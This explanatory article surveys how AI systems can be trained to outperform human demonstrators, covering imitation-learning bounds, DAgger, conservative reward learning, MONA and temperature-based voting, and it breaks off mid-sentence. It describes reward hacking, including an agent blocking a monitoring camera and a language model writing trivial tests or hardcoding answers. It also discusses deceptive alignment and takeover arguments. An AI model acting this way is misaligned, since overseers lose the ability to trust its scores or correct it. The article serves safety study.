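# Training AI models to outperform human demonstrators: imitation, conservative reward learning and approval-based optimisation

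## What it means to outperform a demonstrator

Engineers often train AI systems on examples of people doing a task, such as games between strong players, recordings of someone steering a robot arm, or pages of human writing. The *demonstrator* is the person in the examples, or any other trusted source of behaviour, such as a slow but reliable planning program. Copying the demonstrator is a fairly safe way to get competent behaviour, but it doesn't usually produce anything better than the demonstrator. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) describes this as a common point of confusion, since the usual aim is to reproduce what the expert does rather than to find superior strategies. A faithful copy also reproduces the expert's mistakes, which is the problem that motivates *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement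 Learning* (2025). Designers who want to exceed the demonstrator's level usually have to add something to the training, and any attempt to do so carries some risk that the system learns to score well without doing the task well.

### States, actions and values

A *state* is the situation in which the system has to act, and an *action* is what it does there. In Go, the state is the board position, and an action is placing a stone or passing. For a language model that writes programs, the state might be the request plus everything written so far, and the action might be the next reply. A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state, for example "in this position, play the corner 60% of the time and the side 40%". *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) uses $\pi_E(a \mid s)$ for the demonstrator's probability of taking action $a$ in state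 $s$. The training data are *trajectories*, which are recorded sequences of the states the demonstrator faced and the actions taken in them.

A *reward* is a number attached to a step, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards over the whole task. In Go every step before the last can carry a reward of zero, with all the credit arriving when someone wins. The *value* $V$ of a state is the return to expect from there onwards if a given policy carries on playing. The value $Q$ of an action is the return to expect from taking that one action and then following the policy. Suppose a win counts 1 and a loss 0. If a player wins 60 games in 100 from some position, the position has $V = 0.6$ for that player. If the same player wins only 45 in 100 after capturing a particular group of stones, the capture has $Q = 0.45$, so it is a poor move in spite of the immediate gain. In symbols, for a task that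 ends at step $T$,

$$V^{\pi}(s_i) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{j=i}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\Big], \qquad Q^{\pi}(s_i, a) = r(s_i, a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V^{\pi}(s_{i+1})\big],$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

*Ordinary RL* (reinforcement learning) trains each action on the rewards from the rest of the task, so it pushes the policy towards actions with high $Q$. The *optimisation horizon* is the number of future steps whose rewards influence the training of the current action, which in ordinary RL is all the remaining steps.

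The *true return* is how well the system did by the standard the designers care about, summed over the whole task. The *measured reward* is the score available during training. The two coincide in Go, because the rules determine who won, but they may differ in programming, where code can pass every existing test and still fail its users.

### Senses of "better"

The weakest claim is that a system beats the demonstrator's average. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) is an example. It covers six Atari video games and sets the demonstrator's average score in each to 1. A method called ILDE, which adds exploration to imitation, averaged 5.33 on that scale, while VAIL, an established imitation method, averaged 0.37. Those differences are large, but they only show that ILDE beat the demonstrator's average, and only on game score. ILDE's results also varied a lot by game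 (7.31 in DemonAttack, 2.64 in BattleZone), so a few games account for much of the 5.33 average.

With several demonstrators there is a stricter bar, which is to beat the best of them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, make this their definition. If $R$ is the average reward on some set of test situations, $f_1, \dots, f_k$ are the demonstrators and $\hat f$ is the trained model, they require

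$$R(\hat f) > \max_{i} R(f_i).$$

A perfect copy of the whole group can't outperform the best demonstrator. It makes each demonstrator's choices in proportion to their share of the data, so its expected reward is the group's average, and an average can't exceed the highest value in it. For example, if three players contribute equal amounts of data and score 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, a perfect copy scores 0.6 on average, which is better than two of the players but well below the third.

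A system can also outperform a demonstrator by being more consistent. If a player finds the right move nine times in ten and otherwise moves at random, a system that always plays the right move wins more games, even though it has no knowledge that the player lacked.

Roboticists treat speed as a separate goal. In *DemoSpeedup* (2025), robot policies ran up to three times faster than those trained on normal-speed demonstrations and completed their tasks as reliably. *SAIL* (2025) distinguishes performing a task faster than the demonstrator from performing it better, and reports that some earlier self-improving methods sped up execution by only 1.1 to 1.3 times, with some loss of success. *SpeedTuning* (2026) uses imitation to learn the movements and reinforcement learning to set their speed. Speed and quality interact because a faster arm hits things harder, so matching the expert at normal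 speed is no evidence of matching the expert at other speeds. *Does Imitation Learning Preserve Temporal Robustness in Dexterous Manipulation?* (2026) addresses this gap by testing expert and learner side by side at each speed.

In the most ambitious sense, outperforming a demonstrator means using strategies that no demonstrator knew. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues compared two networks with the same architecture, one trained to predict expert human moves and the other trained purely by playing against itself. The self-taught network was worse at predicting human moves, but it beat the other within 24 hours of training and came to prefer corner sequences that professionals had not known. In chess, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) identifies features in the games of the self-taught program AlphaZero that are absent from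 human games. Four leading grandmasters solved more puzzles after studying examples of these new concepts. Experts can therefore grasp a strategy that nobody knew once someone shows it to them, which matters for any training method that relies on human judgement.

### When the score and the task come apart

Go is a favourable case for the last sense of "better", because a baffling move that wins the game is a good move. The standard example is Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an apparent blunder that top players later understood to be brilliant. Daniel Filan, who follows computer Go and interviewed the paper's co-author David Lindner in 2025, remembers a milder reaction, in which commentators found the move unusual and weren't sure it was best but didn't dismiss it. When the measured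 reward is less exact than the rules of Go, a strange strategy with a high score may be a discovery, or the score may be wrong. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that people can always tell which.

*Reward hacking* means earning a high measured reward by behaviour the designers would reject if they understood it. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) gives the idea a formal shape for scores that combine several rewards, and the same shape serves for a single score. Write $J_m(\pi)$ for the expected measured reward of a policy and $J^*(\pi)$ for its expected true return, and let $\pi_m$ be a policy that maximises $J_m$. Hacking occurs when some other policy $\pi$ satisfies

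$$J_m(\pi_m) > J_m(\pi) \quad \text{and} \quad J^*(\pi_m) < J^*(\pi).$$

The score strictly favours its own winner, and the designers' standard strictly favours the alternative.

Stronger optimisation makes this more likely because selecting by score favours policies that the score overrates as well as policies that are good. A strong search finds errors in the score that a weak one would usually miss, partly because it takes the policy into situations where nobody checked the score. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) treats reward hacking as a structural consequence of optimising an imperfect score rather than an incidental bug.

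Farquhar and colleagues divide hacks into two kinds. In *single-step* reward hacking, the policy receives a high reward for one undesired action, as when a chatbot gets a good rating for endorsing a user's mistaken belief. In *multi-step* reward hacking, the policy achieves a high return by following an undesired strategy over several steps, at least two of which are needed for that return and not enough on their own.

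Their grid-world task Camera Dropbox is a very simple example of a multi-step hack. The agent is meant to push one of two blocks into a hole. It gets a reward of 1 for each block that goes in and loses 0.01 for each step. A camera monitors the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a block dropping in. If the agent first pushes a block into the camera's line of sight, it can then push both blocks into the hole and get both rewards. The blocking move gives no immediate reward. Its $Q$ is high only because it makes the second reward possible, and ordinary RL propagates that reward back to it. Filan calls such moves investments in later reward hacking, which seems fair.

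Both kinds of hack can occur in one task. In another of Farquhar and colleagues' environments, a language model writes tests for a programming problem and then writes code, which earns reward for passing those tests. Writing trivially easy tests and then code that passes them without solving the problem is a two-step hack. Writing code that recognises each test input and returns the stored answer is a single-step hack, because it works whatever happened in the first step. The distinction depends on how steps are defined. For Farquhar and colleagues, a step ends when a reward arrives or when the environment gives a response that the policy could adapt to. If the designers asked for tests and code in a single reply, the two-step hack would become a single-step one. That change alone would not make the hack easy to catch, because long steps are also hard to judge.

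Still, there are good reasons to expect multi-step hacks to be worse. There are far more sequences of actions than single actions, and an early step can spoil the evaluation of a later one. Lindner added in the interview with Filan that a long sequence of moves that look odd but not terrible can lead to situations people don't understand, where they rely on the numerical score because they have little else. It is less clear how suspicious the early moves look, and this probably varies with the task. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* emphasises strategies whose steps are individually innocuous, whereas Lindner expects the preparatory steps to look weird for the task.

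### A constructed example

This example and its numbers are invented for illustration. A demonstrator has four strategies for a task scored by an automatic check.

| Strategy | How often the demonstrator uses it | True return | Measured reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: standard | 80% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B: better | 19% | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| C: unfamiliar and excellent | 0.9% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| D: interferes with the check, then exploits it | 0.1% | 0 | 1.0 |

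The demonstrator's mean true return is $0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.19 \times 0.7 + 0.009 \times 0.9 + 0.001 \times 0 = 0.541$. The mean measured reward is 0.542, so the faulty check does almost no harm at the demonstrator's own frequencies. Ordinary RL on the measured reward picks D, provided it tries D often enough during training to learn its reward. Measured reward then rises to 1.0 and true return falls to 0, below the 0.5 from the demonstrator's most common strategy.

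The true return can rise before it declines. Suppose that, instead of running RL, someone draws a batch of attempts from the demonstrator and keeps the one with the highest measured reward. The expected true return of the chosen attempt is 0.69 with batches of ten and 0.74 with batches of a hundred. With batches of a thousand, it drops to 0.33, because D appears in about 63% of batches and is chosen whenever it appears. The expected measured reward rises throughout, from 0.70 to 0.84 to 0.96, so someone tracking only that score would miss the drop.

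The best available result is 0.9, from always using C. But C and D are hard to tell apart during training, because both are rare and both score better than anything familiar. They differ only slightly in measured reward, and D's is higher. Distinguishing them requires information from outside the training process, such as a test of real improvement that isn't used in training.

### Where improvement can come from

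*Imitation learning* trains a policy to act as the demonstrator would, without a reward. Any improvement must therefore come from good behaviour in the demonstrations, which the trained policy either shows more reliably than its sources did or combines in new ways. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) names three routes: skill denoising, which removes errors; skill selection, which draws on whichever source is good at the task; and skill generalisation, which extends what the sources knew to cases beyond any one of them. Because training uses no score, the policy has none to exploit, but a perfect copy would still use D one time in a thousand, as the demonstrator does.

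*Conservative reward learning* tries to improve on the demonstrator by searching for behaviour that earns more reward. The designers supply the reward or infer it from the demonstrations, which Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe as asking why the expert acts and not just how. A penalty on uncertainty or on departure from the demonstrator's behaviour constrains the search. One version, pessimism, chooses the policy whose worst plausible value is highest. Another, which Filan describes in discussing the work of the researcher Michael Cohen, considers only actions that the human has some probability of taking and maximises reward among those. The drawback is that caution that rules out D in the table because it is rare may well rule out C too.

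In approval-based training, an *overseer*, which can be a person or a system, judges the model's actions. *Approval* is the overseer's judgement of how useful an action will be for the rest of the task, made before any outcomes are visible. MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) trains each step only on its immediate reward plus this approval. The model can outperform a demonstrator because people can often recognise a better plan than they could devise. In his interview with Filan, Lindner gives the example of a research proposal that he would never have thought of but can immediately see is a great idea. The model learns C if the overseer can see the merit of C's steps in advance, and training doesn't reinforce D unless interfering with the check also looks like a good idea at the time.

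## Training an imitator that matches the demonstrator

*Behavioural cloning* is the simplest way to copy a demonstrator. It treats the job as a prediction problem: given the state, predict the demonstrator's action. The engineers first record $n$ demonstrations, each a sequence of $T$ states and actions. They then look for the policy that makes the recorded actions as probable as possible (maximum likelihood), which means minimising

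$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log\frac{1}{\pi(a_t^i \mid s_t^i)},$$

where $s_t^i$ and $a_t^i$ are the state and action at step $t$ of demonstration $i$. The penalty is small if the policy gave the recorded action a high probability and very large if it gave that action almost none. Finally they deploy the policy and let it act by itself. Language models learn to predict text in the same way, with the text so far as the state and the next piece of text as the action.

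Because cloning uses no reward, its training loss doesn't account for how much an error affects the task. An error that ruins the task can add the same amount to the loss as one that makes no difference.

### Why small errors compound

Behavioural cloning trains the policy on the states that the demonstrator visited. After deployment, the policy's own actions affect which states come next, and one mistake can lead to a state that appears in no demonstration. For example, a driver who stays in the middle of the road never shows how to get back from the verge. If a policy cloned from that driver drifts onto the verge, it has no example to copy, so its next action is more likely to be wrong too.

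A rough calculation gives the size of the effect. Suppose that the policy departs from the demonstrator's choice with probability $\epsilon$ at each step, and that a bad step costs at most 1. In the worst case the policy never recovers from its first mistake and loses 1 at every step from then on. The first mistake falls at step $t$ with probability $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$ and costs $T-t+1$, so the expected loss is

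$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}(T-t+1) \;\le\; \epsilon T^2,$$

because there are $T$ terms and none exceeds $\epsilon T$. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, use this sum to explain the classical quadratic bound.

With a 1% error rate over 100 steps, the quadratic bound on the loss is 100, the maximum possible, so it guarantees nothing. The sum is about 37, which is still a large loss for a policy that is right 99% of the time. At an error rate of 0.1%, the bound is 10 and the sum is about 5.

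Most of the damage comes from the assumption that the policy never recovers. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can cost if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. On a wide, empty road $u$ is small, and on a cliff edge it is close to the value of the whole remaining trip. Now imagine that the learner drives for the first $t$ steps and the demonstrator drives the rest. Moving the handover one step later makes a difference only if the learner picks a different action at that step, and then it costs at most $u$. Adding up these changes over the whole task gives an expected loss of at most

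$$u\,T\,\epsilon .$$

With $u = 1$, a 1% error rate over 100 steps now allows a loss of 1, and with $u = 100$ it allows 100 again. The two bounds also define $\epsilon$ differently. The quadratic bound uses the error rate in the demonstrator's states, which cloning can estimate from its own data. The linear bound uses the error rate in the states that the learner reaches, which can't be estimated from demonstrations alone. A policy with a 1% error rate in the demonstrator's states could have a much higher one in the states it reaches itself.

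### DAgger: asking about the learner's own states

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduces DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which targets the second error rate by collecting data in the states the learner reaches. DAgger starts with ordinary cloning. The cloned policy then acts in the environment, and the demonstrator labels each state it reaches with the action they would have taken there. The engineers add these labelled states to the earlier data, fit a new policy to all of it, and repeat. At the end they keep the policy that does best in validation. In the early rounds the demonstrator can also take some of the actions, so that a very bad policy doesn't fill the dataset with states that a better one would never reach.

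After a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, the best policy in the sequence is guaranteed an expected loss of at most $uT\epsilon_N$ plus a constant that doesn't grow with the length of the task. Here $\epsilon_N$ is the lowest error rate that any single policy of the chosen type could achieve across the states from all $N$ rounds. The loss of 1 in the example therefore leaves out the constant, and it depends on some policy of the chosen type being 99% accurate in messy states as well as tidy ones.

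In the racing game Super Tux Kart, Ross and colleagues trained a simple linear controller from a human's demonstrations to steer round a track that floats in space. Cloning didn't improve with more laps of data, because the human's laps were much alike and didn't show how to recover from mistakes. After 15 rounds of about one lap each, DAgger produced a controller that never fell off. In Super Mario Bros. the demonstrator was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. It always jumped over obstacles from some distance away, so a cloned Mario that ended up right against an obstacle often got stuck. DAgger reached such positions during training and learned to get out of them.

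Even so, its best version travelled 3,030 units on average in stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. The planner could simulate the exact consequences of future actions, while the learner had only features of the current and recent images, and more labels can't supply the missing information.

DAgger also needs a demonstrator who is available throughout training and knows what to do in situations they would never have got into. It also requires letting the partly trained policy act, which is much riskier on a public road than in a video game.

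### How many demonstrations a long task needs

Quadratic growth might be a weakness of cloning or a limit on imitation in general. Rajaraman and colleagues show that without further assumptions it is a limit. They consider tasks with a finite number of states $S$, where the right action in a state may differ from one step to the next. For any learner they can construct a task on which its expected loss is at least of order

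$$\frac{S\,T^2}{n}.$$

This holds even if the demonstrator never acts at random and the learner can query the demonstrator while acting. The learner has to guess in states that did not appear in training, and a wrong guess lowers its reward for the rest of the episode. Cloning achieves the same rate, so DAgger can improve on cloning by at most a constant factor on the worst tasks. This is consistent with the linear bound because $u$ grows with $T$ on those tasks.

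Knowing how actions change the state does help. If the learner has an exact model of the environment, as a roboticist with a good simulator nearly does, an algorithm by Rajaraman and colleagues can reduce the growth from $T^2$ to $T^{3/2}$. It copies the demonstrator in every state that appears in one half of the demonstrations. In other states, it chooses actions so that its state visits match those in the other half.

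In this construction, the imitator learns each step separately, so learning what to do at step 10 doesn't help it at step 11. But most real imitators are neural networks that use the same parameters at every step. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyses that case and finds that plain cloning with the logarithmic loss above does much better than the quadratic bound suggests.

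Their argument counts whole trajectories instead of steps. Let $\rho$ be the share of trajectories in which the learner's choice differs from the demonstrator's at least once, and let $R$ be the range of the total reward for the task. The expected loss is then at most $R\rho$, because only trajectories with a disagreement can lose reward. $\rho$ is the same whether the learner or the demonstrator chooses the actions, since the two policies visit the same states until they first disagree. The shift from the demonstrator's states to the learner's, which caused the earlier problems, therefore doesn't weaken this bound.

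Demonstrations reduce $\rho$ at a rate that doesn't depend on their length. Take a candidate policy that would disagree with the demonstrator somewhere in 5% of trajectories. Each demonstration has a 5% chance of exposing it, whether the task has 100 steps or 10,000, and after 200 demonstrations its chance of escaping detection is below 1 in 25,000. If there are $|\Pi|$ candidate policies and the demonstrator's is one of them, Foster and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$

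$$J^*(\pi_E) - J^*(\hat\pi) \;\le\; 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $\pi_E$ is a deterministic demonstrator and $\hat\pi$ is the cloned policy. With a million candidates, 1,000 demonstrations and 95% confidence, the loss is at most 14% of the reward range, and $T$ appears nowhere.

The 1% error rate over 100 steps is still bad. If the errors are independent, 63% of trajectories contain at least one, and the new bound allows a loss of 63. The difference is in the number of demonstrations needed to reduce $\rho$. The table shows how the worst-case loss grows in the main cases, omitting constants and logarithms and assuming that the demonstrator's policy is among the candidates.

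| Parameters | Demonstrator | Reward | Loss grows as | Demonstrations needed for the same loss if the task is ten times longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate for each step | Deterministic | Up to 1 per step | $T^2/n$ | 100 times as many |
| Shared across steps | Deterministic | Up to 1 per step | $T/n$ | 10 times as many |
| Shared across steps | Deterministic | Fixed total | $1/n$ | The same number |
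| Shared across steps | Partly random | Up to 1 per step | $T/\sqrt{n}$ | 100 times as many |
| Shared across steps | Partly random | Fixed total | $1/\sqrt{n}$ | The same number |

The imitator's loss of reward does not grow with the number of steps if the total reward stays in a fixed range, the policy shares its parameters across steps, and the candidate policies include the demonstrator's. If the reward is instead up to 1 per step, the loss grows with the number of steps but remains a constant share of the total available reward. Copying demonstrators who act partly at random, as people do when they write or talk, takes more demonstrations. Halving the loss then takes about four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many.

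The theory relies heavily on the assumption that the candidates include a perfect copy of the demonstrator. Foster and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, and the imitator's shortfall didn't grow with the length of the task. But their demonstrators were neural networks, and each imitator had the same architecture as the network it copied, which guaranteed that a perfect copy existed. On a third task, closing nested brackets in the right order, longer sequences required a more complex demonstrator, and the shortfall did grow. When the demonstrator is human, there is no guarantee that the candidates include a perfect copy. If they can only approximate the demonstrator, the shortfall may again depend on the length of the task, depending on how one measures the quality of the approximation.

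In the worst case, live queries don't beat cloning for policies with shared parameters, but they can help a lot on particular tasks. Foster and colleagues give a two-step example in which the demonstrator's behaviour at the first step is very hard to copy, but a wrong choice there is easy to correct at the second. A cloned policy has to learn the hard step, whereas DAgger can skip it and learn the correction. They acknowledge that the example is contrived, but many real tasks probably have a similar structure.

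### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

All these results assume that the task starts afresh after each attempt. But a program that handles a firm's clients can't restart a relationship it has spoiled. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) drops this assumption. Its imitator acts from the first step, without a separate training phase, and hands the decision to the demonstrator when it doesn't know enough.

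The imitator keeps a set of models of the demonstrator, each weighted by how well it has predicted the demonstrator's choices so far. It ranks the models by weight and uses a model only if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it, where $\alpha$ is a small number that the designers choose. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the demonstrator to act instead.

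Suppose the imitator is considering two models of the demonstrator. One gives action A probability 0.7 and action B 0.3, and the other gives A 0.6 and B 0.4. The imitator takes A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.3, the lower of the two models' values for each action, and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability of 0.1. If the second model had instead given A 0.1 and a third action C 0.9, the imitator would take A with probability 0.1 and ask with probability 0.9. It would never choose B or C itself, because each has probability zero under one of the models. The imitator can still act when the models are quite uncertain about what the demonstrator will do next, provided that they assign the same probabilities.

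Cohen and colleagues prove several bounds on this procedure. Let $w$ be the weight that the imitator gives to the true model of the demonstrator at the start, and let $|\mathcal{A}|$ be the number of possible actions. The true model stays among those that the imitator takes seriously, for ever, with probability at least $1 - \alpha/w$. If $\theta_t$ is the probability of asking at step $t$, then

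$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta_t^3\Big] \;\le\; \frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{\alpha^{3}}\Big(\frac{24}{w}+12\Big).$$

The sum is finite, so the probability of asking must shrink towards zero, although the imitator may never stop asking. A bad event that would have been very unlikely with the demonstrator in charge throughout also stays unlikely with the imitator in charge. This result needs no limit on how bad the event is, whereas most guarantees in this field rely on a known maximum.

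The parameter $\alpha$ sets the trade-off between safety and queries. A smaller $\alpha$ keeps more models under consideration, so the imitator is less likely to discard the true one, but it also finds more disagreement and queries more often. With a small $\alpha$, the formal bounds are very weak. If there are ten actions, $w$ is 0.001 and $\alpha$ is 0.00001, the chance of never discarding the true model is 99%, but the bound on the sum is about $2.4 \times 10^{20}$. An imitator could query at every step for longer than any practical lifetime without exceeding it. With the same values, the bound on bad events is useful only if the demonstrator's probability of causing the event is below one in $10^{2{,}000{,}000}$. Starting with a long stretch of pure demonstration helps, because it raises the weight on the true model. If $w$ is 0.5 and $\alpha$ is 0.005, the bound on the sum falls to about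 5 billion.

Results in a small test were far better than these numbers. Cohen and colleagues simulated a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. A client leaves after finding strong evidence that the recommendations don't follow their tastes. The imitator had about half a million models of the agent and asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps. That was roughly 4% of the cases that called for a recommendation. No client left in any of the 20 runs, but the imitator's models included the true agent.

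The proofs also assume that the true demonstrator is among the models the imitator considers. If it isn't, the most probable models may all predict an action that the demonstrator would never take, and the imitator will take it without asking the demonstrator. In theory the set of models can be extremely broad, such as all programs that run within a certain time limit, but no real computer could work through them all. Cohen and colleagues accept that the assumption is unrealistic in many settings. They think it plausible that a good enough approximation of the demonstrator would also keep bad events rare, but they haven't proved it.

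### Is imitation safe?

If an imitator matches a human closely, it should be about as dangerous as a human. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) use this idea to argue that imitation learning probably won't cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. A system that took control and then let everyone die would therefore be a very poor imitation of a person. Imitation training strongly discourages such behaviour because the mismatch is easy to detect.

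Their conclusion still allows many lesser harms, because an imitator copies human faults as well as skills. If a demonstrator falsifies one report in 1,000, a perfect copy that writes a million reports will falsify about 1,000 of them. This adds nothing to the loss in any of the bounds above, since they all measure distance from the demonstrator. Choosing better demonstrators or filtering their data can help, but only with faults that somebody has noticed.

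The argument about extinction also has a gap. Nobody has had a realistic chance of controlling the world, so the record of human behaviour doesn't show what people would do with much greater abilities. Cohen and Hutter discuss a case that provides part of an answer, in which a language model continues a story about an AI that seizes power. They reply that a human author doesn't know how to take over the world, so a faithful continuation would contain a plan that would work only in the story. This suggests that the safety of imitation comes from limited ability as much as from decent motives, so this answer is less reassuring for imitators that can outperform all their demonstrators.

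An imitator may also confuse causes with effects. Suppose a driving policy can see a dashboard light that comes on just after the driver brakes. The rule "brake if the light is on" predicts the recorded actions very well. In a trip of 1,000 steps with five stops, it is wrong only when the driver starts braking and when the driver releases the brake, which makes ten errors, or 1%. But a policy that follows this rule never brakes when it drives alone, because the light never comes on. The low per-step error rate hides this problem, but measuring the share of trajectories with at least one error would reveal it, since every trip with a stop contains one. DAgger would also expose the problem, because the policy would soon reach a red light at full speed and the demonstrator would label that state "brake".

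This kind of confusion can easily kill someone, but it doesn't give a system any aim of its own. Cohen and Hutter assume an advanced imitator that imitates well, so their argument doesn't apply to systems that often make errors like treating the light as the cause of braking.

Most of the six objections that Cohen and Hutter discuss concern imitators that acquire goals. One, which they attribute to Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that a system able to simulate human planning must contain a planner, and gaining power over people may serve the planner's goals. They answer that imitating people requires human-level planning, which rarely involves taking over the world. They also point out that a program can work out a plan without carrying it out. For example, it can calculate which emails would get a factory built without sending any.

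David Krueger raises another concern. "Achieve this goal in the best possible way" may be a simpler description of some human actions than "achieve it as a human would", so the imitator may learn the first and then pursue the goal far more ruthlessly than any person would. Cohen and Hutter reply that the model has to fit all the data, and that a model that acts like a human in most situations and like a perfect optimiser in a few is more complicated than one that always acts like a human. This seems right for broad datasets, but less clearly right for narrow ones where the demonstrators were nearly always close to optimal.

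The most serious of these objections is deceptive alignment, which Cohen and Hutter reconstruct from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. In this scenario, part of the network has its own goal and has worked out that training will alter that part if the network's output departs from human behaviour. It therefore imitates well throughout training to keep its goal, then acts on the goal after deployment. It would match the demonstrations as well as an honest imitator does, so comparing the two on those data wouldn't expose it.

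Cohen and Hutter's first reply is that the scheming part would need to believe that the world continues after the next training update and that its outputs affect that world. Predicting people requires a detailed model of the world, but not of one's own influence on it. Modelling that influence would add complexity that fitting the training data doesn't require. This argument is plausible for cloning from recorded data but weaker for DAgger and for Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's imitator, where the learner's actions influence what it sees next.

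Their second reply is that the scheming part's only useful job during training is to approve the output of whatever part of the network simulates people. A constant "yes" would do that job equally well, so training should gradually erode the scheming part or put its parameters to better use. This argument doesn't depend on the network's beliefs, which makes it the stronger of the two for a pure imitator. But it is a prediction about how training changes a network, and Cohen and Hutter support it with reasoning, not experiments. They give it less weight than their first reply because it depends on the network's design and gets more complicated if the same parameters do both the scheming and the simulating.

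Few leading AI systems are pure imitators. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) write in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that all the most advanced language models of the time were trained with reinforcement learning, with a penalty for departing from a purely predictive base model. Cohen and Hutter defend only purely predictive systems, and they consider agents trained to plan competently over the long term far more dangerous.

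## How imitation alone can exceed the demonstrator

The bounds on imitation limit how far a policy can fall short of its demonstrator, so at best they guarantee equal performance. Designers can still get a system to outperform the demonstrator without adding a reward, either by using the finished imitator differently or by changing what it imitates.

### Voting away independent mistakes

Suppose that three demonstrators face the same yes-or-no decisions, that each is right in 60% of cases, and that their mistakes are independent. The majority is right whenever at least two of them are, which happens with probability

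$$0.6^3 + 3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 0.648.$$

With eleven demonstrators the figure is about 75%. But if each were right in only 40% of cases, the majority of three would be right in 35%, less often than any of them alone. And if all three made the same mistakes, the majority would be no more accurate than each of them.

An imitator trained on everyone's choices can take this vote automatically. Where two of the three demonstrators would say yes, a perfect copy says yes with probability 2/3. If it samples its answers at those rates, it is right 60% of the time, like the average demonstrator. To get the majority's answer, the designers lower the *temperature* $\tau$, a setting that controls how random the choice of action is:

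$$\pi_\tau(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s)^{1/\tau}}.$$

At a temperature of 1, the policy is unchanged. At 0.5, the probability of yes rises from 2/3 to 80%, and at 0.1 it is 99.9%. Near zero, the policy always takes the most common action.

Zhang and colleagues prove that low-temperature sampling also removes a single demonstrator's random mistakes, because the right move is still the most common one in every position. So demonstrators who are right 60% of the time can produce a policy that is right 64.8% of the time if their mistakes are fixed habits, or one that is always right if their mistakes are random.

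Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess. They trained three networks, each with 50 million parameters, to predict the next move in games from the website Lichess. The first was trained only on players rated up to 1000, the second on players up to 1300, and the third on players up to 1500. The training data contained only the written moves and the result of each game, without the board or the rules. They then rated each network from 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three difficulty levels. The first two networks both reached about 1500 at a temperature of 0.001, but didn't exceed the players in their data at a temperature of 1. The third didn't get past 1500 even at low temperature.

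Much of the gain came from a small share of positions. In 100 games played by the network trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This is consistent with the idea that weak players do reasonably well until they blunder, and that different players blunder in different positions.

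Zhang and colleagues attribute the third network's failure to a lack of variety in its data. They suggest that random slips roughly account for the difference between a player rated 1000 and one rated 1500, but not for the difference between 1500 and 2000. In common positions, the choices were indeed less varied in the datasets with higher cut-offs. Their explanation is plausible, but none of the three networks got much past 1500, and a limit on how well a small network can play without seeing the board would produce the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues claim only that the method removes errors, and they present no evidence that it leads to solutions a human expert couldn't devise.

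The right answer can be the most common one without a majority if the wrong answers are scattered. Abreu and colleagues created simulated experts who wrote about a fictional world. Each expert knew a random 20% of the facts and held false beliefs about the rest. With 100 experts, about 20 agree on the truth on a typical question, while the other 80 spread their answers over many different errors. A small language model trained on these experts' writing completed over 80% of the facts correctly when it always gave its most probable answer. When it sampled its answers at a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to a single expert's.

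Voting fails when the most common choice isn't the best one. In the constructed example with four strategies, the demonstrator uses the standard strategy A 80% of the time, so a policy with a temperature near zero always uses A. Its true return is 0.5, below the demonstrator's mean of 0.541, because it never uses the better strategy B or the excellent strategy C. Lowering the temperature makes rare strategies rarer, whether they are good or bad. Even a temperature of 0.5 reduces the mean return to 0.511, but it also makes the copy safer by reducing the chance of D, the strategy that interferes with the check, from one in 1,000 to about one in 676,000.

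### Working out who is skilled at what

If nine writers in ten repeat the same legal myth, taking the majority answer reproduces it. But an imitator may still do better than any of its sources if the people who understand a subject write more about it than those who don't.

Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer each answer 90% of the questions in their own field correctly and 30% in the other's. On an even mix of questions, each scores 60%. If both write equally about both fields, a plain copy of the pair also scores 60%. If the lawyer writes 80% of the text about law and the cryptographer writes 80% of the text about cryptography, the copy scores $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.78$, without changing the sampling temperature. The proof that a plain copy can't beat its best demonstrator doesn't apply here, because it assumes that each demonstrator's share of the data is the same in every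 situation.

For two demonstrators $a$ and $b$, Abreu and colleagues show that a plain copy can beat both only if

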